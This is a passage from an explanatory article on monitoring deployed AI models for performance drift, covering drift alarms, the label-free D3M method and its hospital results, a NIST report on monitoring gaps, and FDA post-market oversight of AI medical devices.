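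Drift alarms are still worth having, because they take little effort to run and need no labels. The tester can measure how much the inputs normally vary from month to month and set the alarm above that level. When an alarm goes off, the tester should have more recent cases labelled. Retraining the model straight away could waste effort on a harmless change, or train it on faulty data if the cause is a broken connection between two databases.

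### D3M: watching for disagreement between plausible models

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to design an alarm that ignores harmless drift. Their method, D3M, uses the fact that many different models could fit the same training data. These models mostly give the same answers on familiar cases, where the training data constrain them, but start to disagree on unfamiliar cases, where the data no longer do.

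Training hundreds of separate models would be expensive, so D3M gets its alternatives from a single neural network. The last layer of an ordinary network produces one raw score for each possible answer. In D3M, the last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each answer. The average over this range gives the model's normal prediction, and random draws from it stand in for the predictions of other plausible models. The method has three stages:

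1. **Train** the network on labelled data.
2. **Calibrate** the alarm on old cases that were not used in training. Take a random batch, draw several alternative sets of predictions, and count how often each set disagrees with the model's normal predictions. Record the highest disagreement, then repeat with many other batches.
3. **Deploy** the model. Take a batch of new cases of the same size, find the highest disagreement in the same way, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high compared with the recorded values.

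Suppose that on one batch of 100 old patients, three alternatives disagree with the model on 4, 7 and 5 patients. The recorded value is the highest of these, 7. If 95% of the values recorded for all the old batches are below 11, the alarm goes off at 11. A new batch with a highest disagreement of 16 would set it off. If nothing has changed, about one batch in twenty will still set it off by chance, which means two or three false alarms a year for a hospital that checks weekly.

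D3M needs neither labels nor the training data after release, so a hospital can use it without storing another hospital's patient records.

#### Results on hospital patients

The most realistic test used GEMINI, a collection of records from patients in general internal medicine. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on data from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that alarms based on the distance between old and new data went off often over the same period. On this task, at least, years of real drift did little harm to the model's performance, so a hospital that relied on the distance-based alarms would have investigated repeatedly and found almost nothing wrong.

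To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing numbers of people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew. The other methods also caught this shift, so D3M's advantage in the hospital data was fewer needless alarms. A jump from young adults to people over 85 is much more extreme than most changes a hospital would see.

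No method was best on all three public datasets where the researchers knew that performance had fallen. The table gives the share of runs in which each method detected the drop from 50 unlabelled cases, with the false alarm rate set to about 10%.

| Method | Heart disease records | Re-collected CIFAR-10 photographs | Cancer tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, which retrains models during monitoring | 82% | 83% | 96% |
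| A classifier that learns to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |

With only 10 cases, D3M's rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. Its results on the heart disease records varied widely from run to run, a weakness that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. One setting controls how varied the alternative predictions are. If the tester sets it too high, D3M catches every harmful shift but also raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital would have to tune this setting carefully on old data first.

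#### Shifts that D3M cannot see

The mathematical guarantees assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, so they do not cover concept shift. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from a common infection. Patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before, and the plausible models still agree with one another, so nothing triggers a D3M alarm even though all the models now predict too many deaths.

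The alternatives can also make the same mistake, such as confusing old tuberculosis scars with pneumonia, because they differ only in the last layer and so extract the same features from the input.

If the model is poorly trained, the plausible models may already disagree widely on the old cases, and extra disagreement on the new ones may then be hard to notice. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when disagreement on the new data is no higher than on the old, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is barely higher than the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects.

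D3M can also raise false alarms, because plausible models may disagree about cases that the released model gets right. The current version does not work for language models that classify cases by following a written prompt.

### What practitioners say is missing

Few organisations have all of this in place. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the findings in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

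The report identifies the lack of high-quality ground truth datasets as a barrier to checking whether a system still works as intended. It quotes Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also had trouble detecting drift, and some asked whether anybody had measured a baseline before release. Without a baseline, a monitoring team cannot tell whether performance has fallen.

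Several of the other problems affect the steps of a monitoring plan directly:

- **Logging:** records are often scattered across different systems, and they may contain private information that the organisation cannot lawfully share.
- **Triggers:** participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had found an anomaly.
- **Feedback:** most users ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer tend to be the unhappy ones.
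- **Cost:** human reviewers struggle to keep up with a fast-growing system, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring.

Participants seemed more worried about how to measure whether a system still works than about what to measure. Rao and colleagues collected these concerns without ranking them or testing any solutions, so the report is good evidence that practitioners face the problem but doesn't show how often it leads to harm. It focuses on generative AI, though the authors consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI.

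The report also records repeated requests for guidance on monitoring methods. Until such guidance exists, a small random audit is the most useful first step. A clinic that labelled 50 cases a month would have 300 after six months, enough to detect a serious problem even if it could do no other monitoring.

### What US regulators ask of medical devices after release

Medical devices are a useful test of how far regulators have got, because their makers already have legal duties after a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). But most of the agency's publications on monitoring them are drafts, sets of questions or non-binding advice.

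The broadest document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which sets out expectations for performance monitoring (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

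The FDA finished its guidance on planned updates in August 2025. A manufacturer that describes future changes to its model in a "predetermined change control plan" can make those changes to an approved device without a further application, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changed device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer therefore has to set those requirements before it sees how the new version performs. The guidance on what to put in the plan is not binding.

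In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure performance in real use. The questions in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) cover much of a monitoring plan: which measures to use, where the data come from, how to balance expert review with automatic checks, what should trigger a closer look, and how to respond when performance falls. The FDA stressed that the request set no requirements and was not draft guidance.

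Some manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they pointed to the quality systems they must already run, which cover user feedback, complaints and faulty products. Those systems work well when a pump stops, because somebody notices, but much less well when a model misses a tumour, because the doctor may have no reason to complain. Complaint handling therefore cannot replace random audits, though existing quality systems could include them.

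Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. According to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), the agency has acknowledged that its authority to do this is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

A generative AI device that writes free text can fail in many more ways than a device that answers yes or no. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it asked about monitoring after release, among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

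The newest step is a plan to collect the missing data on how AI performs in hospitals. Yesil reports that the FDA has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to build a national tracking system. ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and show the results on public dashboards. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so for now each hospital has to find out for itself whether its models work.
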